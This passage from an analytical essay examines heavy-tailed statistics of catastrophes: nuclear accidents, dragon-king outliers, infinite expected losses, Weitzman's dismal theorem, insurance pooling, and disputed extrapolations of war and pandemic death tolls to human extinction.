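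Exposure alone can produce a heavy tail in death tolls. Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, note that the sizes of large cities follow a power law with an exponent close to 1. If every disaster had the same physical strength, struck one city at random and killed the same share of its people, death tolls would also have an exponent close to 1, up to a limit set by the largest city's population. When physical strength and exposure both have power-law tails and vary independently, the tail of the death toll has the smaller of the two exponents.

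We therefore can't infer the largest possible death toll from the physical limit. The deadliest earthquake on record, in Shaanxi, China, in 1556, had a magnitude of only about 8 but killed around 830,000 people. A similar earthquake under a modern megacity could kill more without being physically unusual.

Death tolls can also change while the hazard stays the same. The cyclone that struck what is now Bangladesh in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people. Cyclone Sidr, which was at least as strong, killed roughly 4,000 in 2007, after the country had built shelters and a warning system. A forecaster can reasonably assume that earthquakes occur at a constant rate over centuries, but has to base estimates of deaths on today's cities and buildings rather than those of 1556.

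### Nuclear accidents

Engineers usually estimate the risk of a nuclear accident from the bottom up, by listing the sequences of failures that could lead to one and estimating the probability and consequences of each. This misses any sequence that nobody thought of. *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (Raju 2016) compares the industry's estimates with the accident record and concludes that the record rules them out at a very high level of confidence. Defenders of the method reply that many of these analyses cover only faults inside the plant during normal operation, so a higher accident rate from all causes doesn't refute them. That may be a valid defence of the method, but it also means that those estimates can't be used as estimates of the total risk.

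*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) analyzes 174 nuclear accidents between 1946 and 2014. It measures severity as cost in 2013 dollars, adding 6 million dollars for each death. The 2011 Fukushima accident, at about 170 billion dollars, accounts for nearly 60% of the total cost.

Wheatley and colleagues counted accidents that cost at least 20 million dollars and divided by the number of reactors in operation. This rate declined from the 1970s and dropped markedly after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. It has not declined significantly since, and they put it at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year, or about one accident a year among 388 reactors. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counted incidents per year without dividing by the number of reactors. That count rose from 0.55 a year in the early industry to 3.6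 between the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and Chernobyl, then fell to slightly above 2.

The severity of nuclear accidents changed around 1980, probably in response to Three Mile Island. The median cost fell from 283 million dollars for the 44 earlier accidents to 77 million for the 59 later ones. But the tail of the cost distribution became heavier, changing from exponential to a power law with a ≈ 0.55, which implies an infinite mean. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better controls suppressed moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones. They also mention that fuller reporting of small accidents could have lowered the median.

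The evidence that extreme accidents became more likely is weaker. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test distinguishes the two periods with a p-value of 0.015, but the test is mostly sensitive to changes near the middle of the distribution, and the median fell. If the later curve had applied before 1980, there would still have been about a 74% chance that none of the 44 accidents was as costly as Fukushima. The data do support the conclusion that the tail since 1980 is very heavy and that the reforms didn't remove it.

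Rose and Sweeting (2016) looked only at accidents in which the reactor core melted. They estimated a rate of one per 3,704 reactor-years, or one every nine or ten years for 388 reactors, and found little or no sign that the industry had learned from past accidents. Core melts are so rare that a real improvement would be hard to detect, so this result is consistent with the fall in accident frequency that Wheatley and colleagues found. At Rose and Sweeting's rate, 400 reactors would have a 34% chance of running for ten years without a core melt.

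### Dragon-kings

A physical limit makes the largest events rarer than a fitted power law predicts. Didier Sornette has argued that they can also be more common than predicted. He calls an event a dragon-king if it is extremely large (a king) and has a different origin from smaller events (a dragon). In Cederman's sandpile picture of war, a great war begins like any other and happens to keep growing. A dragon-king needs an additional mechanism that takes over above a certain size, such as a chain of failures that operators can no longer control. If such a mechanism exists, a curve fitted to ordinary events understates the risk of extreme ones, but there may be warning signs because the extreme events arise differently.

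Radiation releases from nuclear accidents are Sornette's clearest example among industrial disasters. Wheatley and colleagues use a magnitude M = log₁₀(20R), where R is the release in terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity. If R follows a power law, M follows an exponential distribution. Of the fifteen accidents with a magnitude above 3.5, eleven roughly fit an exponential, but Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 accident at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union form a cluster between 7 and 8. The exponential that fits the smaller accidents predicts about 1.2 accidents above 7 and gives about a 3% chance of four or more.

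That simple comparison is too generous, because the cut-off of 7 comes from looking at the cluster. The researchers' main test compares two models of all 15 magnitudes. One is a single exponential. The other is a mixture,

f(x) = π·α·e^(−αx) + (1 − π)·φ(x; μ, σ),

in which a share π of accidents comes from an exponential with rate α and the rest from a bell curve φ with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best fit puts 26% of the accidents in the bell curve, centred on a magnitude of 7.68, and gives each of the four large accidents a probability of at least 94% of belonging to it.

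The mixture fits significantly better, but the two papers report different p-values for what appears to be the same comparison: 0.04 in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* and 0.01 in Wheatley and Sornette. Both p-values are uncertain because the usual theory for this test does not hold when one of the models has no bell curve. With the top 20 accidents instead of the top 15, the p-value is 0.06, and the results of several other tests are not significant.

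Another test uses the gaps between neighbouring events. Sort the logarithms of severity from largest to smallest, x₁ > x₂ > … > xₙ, and weight each gap by its rank:

zᵢ = i·(xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁).

Under a power law, all these weighted gaps have the same average size. The test for whether the r largest events are dragon-kings divides the average of the first r weighted gaps by the average of the rest. A ratio well above 1 means that the largest events are too large to fit the power law. But the test can miss two extreme events of similar size because the gap between them is small. Wheatley and Sornette call this masking, and it is why the test does badly on the radiation cluster.

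The same test on the three costliest nuclear accidents since 1980 gives p-values around 0.1. If we accept the result, the tail exponent above 1.1 billion dollars is 0.4 instead of 0.55, but that estimate is based on only five accidents and has a standard error of 0.19. With the heavier tail, Wheatley and colleagues expect an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 75 years on average, compared with about 125 years if the exponent is 0.55 and the accident rate is the same. In a later summary covering 216 accidents, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette estimate that the chance of such an accident reaches 50% after 60 to 150 years, compared with 50 years in the first paper.

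All of these tests assume that the smaller events follow the fitted curve. Wheatley and Sornette simulated samples of 30 values with no outliers from a distribution with a somewhat heavier tail than the test assumed. Tests that should have falsely detected outliers in 10% of samples did so in 30% to 50%. In about half of the samples, a direct check would not have shown that the assumed curve was wrong.

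Their claim that some epidemics are dragon-kings is much less convincing than their claim about radiation. They fitted a power law to 168 outbreaks since 1960 with more than 300 deaths, which gave a = 1.05, and tested whether older epidemics were outliers. Their test classifies even a 1947 cholera outbreak in Egypt with 10,276 deaths as an outlier (p = 0.002). But about 20 of the recent outbreaks killed at least 4,300 people, so the gap between the cholera outbreak and the next largest is small, and their own formula gives a p-value of at least 0.4.

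The Spanish flu would stand out by any test, since the fitted curve predicts that about 0.0006 of 168 outbreaks would cause 50 million deaths. Wheatley and Sornette attribute its size to troop movements in the First World War and to governments that suppressed news of the disease. But most of the recent outbreaks in their data were confined to one country and occurred after antibiotics and many vaccines had become available. The 1918 pandemic could lie far outside the curve simply because it was a different kind of event from those outbreaks.

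## Expected losses when the average does not settle

A government deciding how much to spend on preventing catastrophes would normally start with expected deaths, the sum of each possible death toll multiplied by its probability. This sum is infinite when the tail exponent a is below 1. Clauset's exponent for interstate wars is 0.53, and Cirillo and Taleb's exponents for armed conflicts and epidemics are also below 1. No event can kill infinitely many people, so a forecaster has to use a finite estimate instead, and the choice of estimate can change the answer by a large factor.

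### Why the mean diverges

For a quantity that can't be negative, the mean equals the area under its exceedance curve. Every event in the tail kills at least u people, where u is the threshold, so the curve stays at 1 up to u and then falls as (x/u)^(−a). The area up to some severity H is therefore

u·[1 + ((H/u)^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a)].

When a is greater than 1, the term (H/u)^(1−a) shrinks towards zero as H grows, and the area approaches u·a/(a − 1). When a is less than 1, the same term grows without limit, and so does the area. At a = 1 the area is u·[1 + ln(H/u)], which grows slowly but without limit.

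The next table starts from Clauset's threshold of 7,061 battle deaths and shows how much each range of death tolls adds to the expected toll of one war.

| Battle deaths | a = 0.53 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,061 to 70,610 | 15,500 | 16,300 | 14,500 |
| 70,610 to 706,100 | 45,900 | 16,300 | 4,600 |
| 706,100 to 7.1 million | 135,000 | 16,300 | 1,400 |
| 7.1 to 71 million | 399,000 | 16,300 | 460 |
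| 71 to 706 million | 1,180,000 | 16,300 | 145 |

Each tenfold increase in war size multiplies the contribution to expected deaths by 10^(1−a). With a = 0.53 this factor is about 3, so the wars in the last row contribute twice as much as all smaller wars combined, although only about one war in 190 is that large. With a = 1.5, wars in the first row account for more than two thirds of expected deaths.

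At a = 0.53, the sample average never settles, so a record with ten times as many wars would typically have an average toll about eight times as high. Chen and Wang (2024) show in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that distributions with an infinite mean are easy to produce. For example, dividing 1 by a random number between 0 and 1 gives a result that follows a power law with a = 1.

The mean of a heavy-tailed distribution can be infinite or undefined. In the St. Petersburg lottery, an old puzzle that Chen and Wang discuss, a player wins 2 dollars with probability 1/2, 4 dollars with probability 1/4, 8 dollars with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible prize adds one dollar to the mean, which is therefore infinite, although few people would pay more than 20 dollars to play. If every second prize is replaced by a loss of the same size, the terms become 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. Their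 total depends on the order in which one adds them, so the mean is undefined. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a tail exponent of 1 in both directions, also has an undefined mean.

Death tolls can't be negative, so their mean may be infinite but is never undefined. A policy, however, can cause more deaths than it prevents. If an alliance could either prevent an enormous war or cause one, and the death tolls in both cases have tail exponents of 1 or less, the expected number of lives it saves is undefined.

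### The assumed limit sets the answer

The formula for the area up to H also gives the mean toll, E[min(X, H)], when no event can kill more than H people. For interstate wars with more than 7,061 battle deaths, it gives these expected tolls.

| Upper limit H | a = 0.39 | a = 0.53 | a = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.6 million (the Second World War) | 1.3 million | 570,000 | 260,000 |
| 100 million | 3.9 million | 1.3 million | 490,000 |
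| 8.2 billion (roughly everyone alive) | 58 million | 10.6 million | 2.1 million |

With the best-fit exponent, raising the limit on a war's death toll from 100 million to 8.2 billion raises the expected toll from 1.3 million to 10.6 million. At 28 such wars per century, expected battle deaths rise from 37 million to about 300 million. We can't determine which limit is right from the 51 wars used to fit the exponent, because none of them came close to either.

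The result also depends on how the curve ends, as Cirillo and Taleb's shadow mean does. The formula counts each war beyond the limit as killing exactly H people. With H at 8.2 billion, about one war in 1,600 exceeds the limit, but these wars contribute 5 million of the 10.6 million expected deaths. A forecaster who excluded them as impossible would get 5.6 million.

Chen and Wang warn that putting bounds on an infinite-mean model can give varying or even misleading results. Although real losses are finite, they defend infinite-mean models because these often fit the data better. That is a good reason to use the models for probabilities within the range of the data, but it doesn't help a government that needs to estimate expected deaths.

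### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that expected harm can diverge even without assuming a power law. He measured harm through future consumption C, with today's level set to 1. He assumed that the marginal utility of consumption, the value of an extra unit, is C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. At η = 2, a common choice, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. Apart from a discount for time, the expected value of C^(−η) is the amount of consumption people today should give up to guarantee one more unit in the future.

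Suppose that ln C follows a bell curve with mean m and a known standard deviation s. Then

E[C^(−η)] = exp(−ηm + η²s²/2),

which is finite. But nobody knows s. A forecaster has to estimate it from n past observations and a prior belief, which Weitzman takes to be proportional to s^(−k). Averaging the bell curve over all the values of s that remain possible gives a Student-t distribution. It looks much like a bell curve in the middle, but its tails are heavier, because a small part of the average comes from very large values of s.

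Let y = −ln C, so that each additional unit of y divides consumption by about 2.7. For large y, the probability density falls as y^(−(n+k)), while marginal utility grows as e^(ηy). An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so expected marginal utility is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them makes the expectation finite. The result also holds if the original curve has no tail, provided that s has no upper limit.

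To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum D below which consumption can't fall. He ties it to the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for a lower risk of death. With η = 2 and a value of life equal to 100 times consumption per person, D is about 1% of today's consumption. He thinks the multiple for the loss of civilization should be much higher. At 1,000 times, D is 0.1%, and an extra unit of consumption in the worst case is worth about a hundred times as much as it is when D is 1%. Under the dismal theorem, expected marginal utility grows without limit as the assumed value of life rises, for any finite number of observations.

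### Replies to the dismal theorem

The economist William Nordhaus objects to the assumption that harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), he points out that a society with such preferences would spend 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 10⁻²⁰. Real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive. He would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

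If η is 2 and n + k is 20, the contributions to expected marginal utility start to grow endlessly only when consumption falls below roughly 1/22,000 of today's level, far less than anyone needs to survive. This is a strong objection to the infinity. Weitzman accepts that the infinity is easy to remove. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011), he calls it "a side show" and says the real problem is that the answer then depends on how one removes it.

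His example is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He fits a normal curve and a power law so that both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 10°C is then 1.4% under the power law and 7 in 10 million under the normal curve. It is hard to tell the two curves apart using data on moderate outcomes, yet an estimate of the cost of climate change could depend mostly on which one is used.

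Even a finite willingness to pay can be very large. Weitzman supposes that 10°C of warming would mean the death of humanity and has a 1 in 20 chance of happening. If people value their own lives at about 200 years of income, each would give up about ten years of income to avoid that risk. He says that this calculation has serious flaws and that small changes in its assumptions would greatly change the result.

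Nordhaus also doubts that the tail is heavy enough to make expected marginal utility infinite. In his simplified version, 1/C has a power-law tail, and expected marginal utility is finite whenever a is greater than η. Counting each death equally is like setting η to 1, so the mean death toll is finite only if a is greater than 1. Weitzman makes a stronger assumption, that the logarithm of consumption has a power-law tail, which makes expected marginal utility infinite for any η above zero.

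To estimate a, Nordhaus used falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The exponent was 4.2 for falls of more than about 15% and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. He reasons that with an exponent of 3, η would have to be at least 4 for the expected value to diverge. But he seems to have applied a rule for densities to the slope of an exceedance curve, and the correct threshold for η is 3. The exponent of 2.4 for the worst falls is only half a standard error above the common value of η = 2, so these data don't rule out divergence. They also describe single countries, which can get help from abroad, whereas a global collapse would leave nobody to provide it.

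Another reply is that physics limits how large the uncertain quantity can be. Nordhaus uses Antarctic ice cores to derive an upper limit of about 12°C on climate sensitivity. Weitzman had argued that such a limit doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how much damage 10 or 12°C of warming would do.

Anthoff and Tol (2022), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, estimated the tail exponent of the social cost of carbon, the harm from emitting one more tonne. Two of three widely used climate-economy models did not support the theorem, while the third did at low discount rates. Anthoff and Tol could not reject the theorem using previously published estimates of the cost. Their test is useful but limited, because a model can only produce the extreme outcomes that its builders allowed for.

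Nordhaus's most useful point for policy is that an infinite expected loss may not affect the decision. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, their part of the tail is the same under every policy, so a comparison of policies can leave it out and count only the part of the tail that each policy changes.

### Why pooling fails

Insurers normally protect themselves against large independent losses by sharing them. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) proved in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* that sharing increases the risk when losses follow a power law with a tail exponent *a* of 1 or less. An equal share of the pooled losses is then more likely than a single loss to exceed any given amount above the smallest possible loss.

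Take two insurers that each face one loss X, measured in millions of dollars, with P(X ≥ x) = 1/x. The smallest loss is 1 million and a is 1. If they split the total equally, each pays at least x when the total reaches 2x. Since both losses are at least 1, this happens whenever either of them reaches 2x − 1. The probability of that is

2/(2x − 1) − 1/(2x − 1)²,

which is greater than 1/x for every x above 1. The true probability is higher still, because two medium losses can also add up to 2x. With reserves of 10 million dollars, an insurer on its own has a 10% chance of ruin, while each member of the pool has an 11.5% chance. The two members of the pool also fail together.

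Heavier tails make the penalty for pooling larger. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) traces the case of two losses with a = 0.5, close to the exponent for wars, to work from 2002. The chance that a single loss reaches x million dollars is 1/√x, and the chance that a half share of the two pooled losses reaches x million is √(2x − 1)/x. With reserves of 100 million dollars, pooling raises the chance of ruin from 10% to 14.1%.

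In a pool of n insurers, each member shares in n times as many losses but pays 1/n of each. A single loss must therefore be n times as large to ruin the members, which makes it n^a times rarer, where a is the tail exponent. For large reserves, pooling multiplies the chance of ruin by about n/n^a, or n^(1−a). Each member of a pool of ten thus has about 3.2 times the risk of an insurer on its own if a = 0.5, and 0.32 times if a = 1.5.

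Chen and colleagues also show that no distribution with a finite mean can produce this penalty at every level of loss. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to power laws with an upper limit, but because these have finite means, the penalty can hold only over part of the range. Suppose losses with a = 0.5 can't exceed 1 billion dollars. With reserves of 100 million, pooling two losses is exactly as harmful as before. With reserves of 600 million, pooling cuts the chance of ruin from 4.1% to less than 0.5%, because neither loss alone can ruin the pool.

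A large enough pool also works when losses have a limit. The average loss in this example is 62 million dollars, so with enough members, reserves of 100 million dollars each would almost always suffice. This requires the losses to be independent, but a world war or a pandemic would hit most members at once.

These results matter for ordinary insurance too. Chen and Wang collect estimates of a between 0.6 and 0.7 for cyber losses and for nuclear accidents, and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. Their *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) describes a market where insurers facing such losses may swap whole risks but never divide them. Insurers can limit the payout on each policy or pass the most extreme losses to investors and governments, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes for AI.

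### Decision rules that still work

A capped expectation is the closest substitute for the ordinary mean, and a government can compare it directly with the cost of prevention, but someone has to choose the cap. Nordhaus suggests a way to check whether the choice matters, using building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners first work out a safe distance for earthquakes that happen at least once a century, then repeat the exercise with ever rarer ones. If the distance stays near 100 metres, the far tail doesn't matter. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, there is no best policy until someone sets a cap. Expected deaths from war also keep growing, nearly tripling with every tenfold increase in the cap, so the choice of cap matters for them.

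Quantiles avoid the problem because they are finite even when the mean is not. On Clauset's best fit, there is a 50% chance that the deadliest interstate war of a century kills at least 7.6 million people in battle and a 10% chance that it kills at least 265 million. But the same fit gives a 1% chance of at least 22 billion deaths, more than the number of people alive, so extreme quantiles need a cap as well. They are also very sensitive to the exponent. At a = 0.67, the toll that has a 10% chance of being reached or exceeded falls from 265 million to 29 million.

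The main objection to quantiles is that they don't measure how bad the outcomes beyond them are. For this reason, financial regulators often use expected shortfall, the average of all losses beyond a chosen quantile. That average is infinite when the tail exponent a is 1 or less. Averaging only the losses between two quantiles gives a finite figure, but the upper quantile is then another arbitrary cap.

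An exceedance limit fixes a death toll and sets the highest acceptable probability of reaching it. For example, a regulator might require that a facility have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing a million or more people. Checking this requires estimating the probability at only one death toll, which is easier than estimating the whole tail. But the rule treats an accident that kills a million people like one that kills a billion. It also fails to limit the total risk if regulators apply it to each facility separately, since 100 facilities that just meet the limit have a combined chance of about 1% per year.

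Precaution means avoiding actions that could cause a catastrophe, even without a reliable estimate of its probability. Weitzman describes his theorem as a strong form of a "generalized precautionary principle". He argues that someone who gives equal credence to a thin and a heavy tail should lean towards the policy suited to the heavy one. For example, with war deaths capped at 8.2 billion, the expected toll is 10.6 million if a = 0.53 and about 21,000 if a = 1.5. Giving the two equal weight yields an expected toll of 5.3 million, almost all of it from the heavier tail.

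But the principle of precaution gives a government no point at which to stop spending, as Nordhaus's asteroid example shows. The harms from precautions may also have heavy tails. Weitzman mentions that carbon dioxide stored underground could escape, and says we should weigh that risk against the risk from climate change.

Chen and Wang suggest a way to compare two options that both have infinite expected losses. They subtract one option's loss from the other's at each quantile and add up the differences. An option with larger losses at every quantile is then clearly worse. But if the two quantile curves cross far out in the tail, the sum can be infinite or undefined, and past events are unlikely to show where the curves cross.

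## Extending fitted tails to the death of everyone

Expected deaths from war depend mostly on wars far larger than any on record, and the largest possible war would kill everyone. Some analysts have extended fitted curves that far. Their estimates of the probability of such a war range from about 1% by 2100 to less than one in ten trillion per year.

### Counting catastrophes

Forecasters can estimate the rate of less extreme catastrophes by counting past ones. Steinhardt, in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, took events from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. He divided each death toll by the world population when the event began, and kept events that killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade. Eleven such events have occurred since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. The table in his draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*,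 lists them as six famines, three epidemics and the two world wars.

Eleven events are enough to estimate a rough rate, with a 95% range of about 1% to 4% a year if they occur independently. The count depends on the ten-year rule, which excludes slower disasters such as the Three Kingdoms wars. It also depends on which death tolls are used. The Great Chinese Famine of 1959–1961 isn't among the eleven, but some estimates would put it above the 1% threshold.

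Steinhardt also gives a rate of 0.2% a year for events that kill at least 10% of humanity, and therefore a 5% chance over 25 years. He got this rate from a line drawn through all 17 events in his table, which goes back to the third century BC. On that line, frequency is proportional to 1/r, where r is the share of humanity killed, so the tail exponent a is 1. He couldn't get the rate by counting events since 1500, because the deadliest, the Second World War, killed 3.1%.

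Only the Black Death (27%) and the plague of Justinian (15%) killed more than 10% of humanity. Two such events in about 2,000 years give a rate of 0.1% a year, with a 95% range of 0.01% to 0.36%, so a rate of 0.2% a year is reasonable. But the slope, a, depends heavily on those two plagues. The Hill formula gives a ≈ 1.4 for all 17 events in Steinhardt's table and 2.7 for the 11 since 1500. With the steeper slope, an event that kills 10% of humanity would occur roughly every 20,000 years instead of every 500.

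### From a war fit to eight billion deaths

Braumoeller's power law gives each war a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing 8 billion battle deaths. Clauset's fit gives almost the same figure. Of his 95 wars, 51 passed the threshold of 7,061 deaths, so the chance per war is

(51/95) · (8,000,000,000/7,061)^(−0.53) ≈ 0.00033.

Moving the exponent two standard errors either way changes this to between 0.5 and 23 in 10,000.

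Clare and Martin (2022), in *How bad could a war get?*, combined Braumoeller's figure with the historical rate of one war every two years. At that rate, about 39 wars would begin by 2100, which gives a 1.2% chance that one of them kills everyone. They present this calculation in order to question it. They found seven works that fit a power law to battle deaths. Only two of these tested other curves, and in both the alternatives also fit well.

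Clare had earlier put the chance at just under 1%. He doubled Braumoeller's figure to allow for civilian deaths, then gave 35% credence to an unchanged risk of war and 65% to a durable peace, in which wars begin 80% less often and are half as likely to cause extinction. Five forecasters from the group Samotsvety put the chance at 0.1%, because they thought killing everyone in a war would be very hard.

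### Grilo's far lower estimate

Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risks, reached a number about two billion times smaller than Clare's. He worked in five steps:

1. He took the battle deaths for each year from 1816 to 2014 in the Correlates of War data and divided them by world population.
2. He kept the worst tenth of the years, about 20, in which more than 0.0153% of humanity died in battle.
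3. He fitted 111 types of distribution to the logarithms of these shares and ranked them by how closely they matched a histogram.
4. He assumed that soldiers make up half of all war deaths, so humanity dies out if battle deaths reach 50% of the population in one year.
5. He multiplied each curve's probability of that by one tenth, because only one year in ten is in the tail, and took the median of the 100 best-fitting curves.

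The result is 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, or once in about 15 trillion years. Grilo calls it a starting estimate that could easily be wrong by many factors of ten and needs adjusting for modern weapons.

When he used only a power law, he got 0.0122% a year, almost exactly Clare's 0.0124%. So counting deaths per year rather than per war makes little difference here. Nearly all of the gap comes from the other 110 curves and from taking the median.

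There is too little data to choose between these curves. The tail contains about 20 years, so the histogram probably has only four or five bars, and 102 of the curves matched it almost perfectly. Yet the curves gave yearly extinction probabilities from zero to almost 3%. Clauset, who commented on a draft, told Grilo that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science", and warned that a close match of this kind doesn't indicate a good fit for heavy-tailed data.

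Grilo also appeals to a theorem from extreme value theory, because his generalized Pareto fit gives an extinction probability of exactly zero. But the theorem is about the death tolls themselves, and he fitted their logarithms, as he concedes in a footnote.

### The replies to Grilo

Clare agreed that his own estimate had been too high but thought Grilo had overcorrected. He objected to using single years, because the years of one long war aren't independent. Grilo replied that a war could kill 8 billion people over a century without ending humanity, since births would replace many of the dead. World population grew during both world wars. Grilo is right about slow wars, but his model treats a war that kills 90% of humanity in one year and the survivors in the next as two unrelated extreme years, so it greatly underestimates the chance of extinction over two years.

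Clare also argued that nobody should believe odds of one in 15 trillion years while nuclear-armed states are in conflict. Grilo answered that people have no reliable intuitions about such small probabilities. His better argument was that for a power law to give an estimate as high as 0.0122% a year, a war that kills a tenth of humanity in a year must have about a 15% chance of killing everyone. Clare found this persuasive and suggested that his own estimate might be ten times too high.

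The same check suggests that Grilo's estimate is too low. If the annual chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity is 1 in 10,000, his estimate implies that fewer than one in a billion such wars would kill everyone.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed testing the method on asteroids. Deaths from asteroids over the past 200 years would imply an extremely low chance of an impact that kills a billion people, although other evidence about impacts implies a much higher chance. Grilo replied that deaths in the worst year of war were within a factor of about 300 of extinction, while asteroid deaths fell short by a factor of at least ten million. This makes the war data more informative, but a factor of 300 is still a long way to extend a curve fitted to 20 years.

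### A small weight on the heavier curve

Greenblatt's main objection was to the median. If several curves fit equally well and only one can be right, the probability of extinction is their average, weighted by how credible each curve is. For a heavy curve with probability p_H and a light one with p_L,

P = w·p_H + (1 − w)·p_L,

where w is the weight on the heavy curve. Take Clauset's power law as the heavy curve, with a chance of 3.3 in 10,000 per war. For the light curve, take a log-normal with a median of 7,900 battle deaths and a factor of ten per standard deviation, which gives about 1 in a billion.

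| Weight on the power law | Chance per war | Chance by 2100, with 39 wars |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 6,000 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1 in 30,000 | 0.13% |
| 1% | 1 in 300,000 | 0.013% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 3 million | 0.0013% |
| 0 | 1 in a billion | 0.000004% |

The log-normal's estimate hardly affects the weighted average unless the power law's weight is as low as about 3 in a million. A single high estimate also dominates the average of Grilo's curves. The 33 best-fitting curves each give an annual probability of at most about 1 in 10 trillion, but the 34th gives 0.02%, which alone raises the average of the 34 to 6 in a million.

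Grilo sees this as a reason to distrust averages, since one badly chosen curve can outweigh all the others. He adds that medians have outperformed means on the forecasting site Metaculus. Greenblatt's rule is correct for rival hypotheses, but it requires sensible weights, and weighting every distribution in a software library equally isn't sensible. The plain average of Grilo's 100 curves is 0.13% a year, about ten times the power law's estimate alone.

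The weight w is the probability that a power law fitted to recorded wars continues to a death toll almost 500 times that of the Second World War. Someone could be fairly confident that the power law describes recorded wars and still think it very unlikely to hold that far.

### How the curve ends

The estimate also depends heavily on how the upper limit is applied. Suppose Clauset's fit holds and 8.2 billion people are alive. With no limit, the chance that a war kills at least 99% of them in battle is 3.3 in 10,000. Cirillo and Taleb's transformation, which bends the curve towards the limit, lowers this to 1.5 in 10,000. If the curve is instead cut off at 8.2 billion, excluding impossible tolls, the chance is about 1.8 in a million, some 80 times lower than with the transformation. Both capped versions give zero chance that a war kills everyone, because both keep the toll below the limit.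 That zero follows from the mathematics and isn't evidence that humanity is safe.

### The opposite result for pandemics

In *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, Grilo found a much higher risk from disease. He used Marani and colleagues' data to estimate the share of humanity that epidemics killed each year from 1500 to 2023. This time he fitted only power laws, and he raised the threshold step by step.

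| Lowest yearly share of humanity killed in the fit | Yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.20% | 0.02% |
| 1.3% | 0.08% |
| 7.30% | 0.0001% |
| 7.39% | 0.001% |
| 10.1% | about 10⁻³⁴ |

Grilo concludes from past data that a pandemic could possibly cause human extinction. He gives little weight to the last row, which rests on two years, 1519 and 1520, both from the same smallpox epidemic in the Americas. The next four worst years, 1545 to 1548, belong to another epidemic there. Because he spread each epidemic's deaths evenly over its duration, the yearly figures are nearly equal, which makes the tail look extremely steep. The steepness therefore depends heavily on the choice to count deaths by year rather than by whole event.

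The higher estimates are doubtful too. To correct for missing records, Grilo assumed that the data include only 4% of epidemic deaths in 1400 and 10% in 1700, proportions he had used for armed conflicts. This assumption multiplies the recorded deaths for 1520 by about 16. The deaths in his six worst years then add up to about half of humanity, or some 250 million people, far more than lived in the Americas. Steinhardt's table puts the same two epidemics at 1.3% and 1.7%.

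One commenter who had analysed the same data found that a power law with a cut-off fit well and gave extreme pandemics a much lower probability. Grilo guesses that the yearly chance of extinction from a natural pandemic is below 10⁻¹⁰, so he doesn't take his own extrapolation at face value.

### Whether a war or disease could reach everyone

Correlates of War includes only soldiers' deaths, so 8 billion battle deaths would require everyone to be a soldier. Clare and Martin note that civilian deaths reduce the number of battle deaths needed for everyone to die. Historically, about one civilian has died for each soldier, and at that ratio 4 billion battle deaths would be enough. But the ratio of civilian to soldier deaths could be far higher in a nuclear or biological war, so a curve for battle deaths is a poor guide to whether such a war would kill everyone.

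Killing also gets harder as survivors become fewer and more scattered. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours objected that a war would be unlikely to continue once 90% of people were dead, though she later said she was leaving aside nuclear, biological and AI weapons. Clare himself had found it hard to imagine the Second World War escalating until it killed every Australian farmer. The political scientists Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky argued in 2004 that the largest wars are already rarer than a power law predicts, because public pressure to end a war grows and the number of possible belligerents and fronts is finite.

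Clare and Martin aren't fully convinced by those explanations. They argue that modern weapons have removed the technological limits of earlier centuries, and they see no death toll at which a war would have to stop. That is a reason not to rule out extinction, but it doesn't show that a power law gives the right probability. If at least 1,000 nuclear weapons explode, the Metaculus forecasts they cite give a 45% chance of more than 4 billion deaths, which they consider too high, and a 2% chance of extinction. On those figures, about one in 20 wars that kill half of humanity would kill everyone, whereas Clauset's exponent implies that more than two in three would.

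Diseases face a similar obstacle, because a pathogen that kills most of its hosts runs out of people to infect. Steinhardt notes that pathogens are more likely to wipe out a species if they can survive for a long time outside a host or live in a second species that they don't kill.

No historical record can include a human extinction, since nobody would be left to write it. Grilo thinks this causes little bias for wars, because survivors could have recorded a war that killed half of humanity, and there has been none. His argument assumes that death tolls rise smoothly towards extinction, so it fails if extinction would come from a separate mechanism without near misses beforehand, as with Sornette's dragon-kings.

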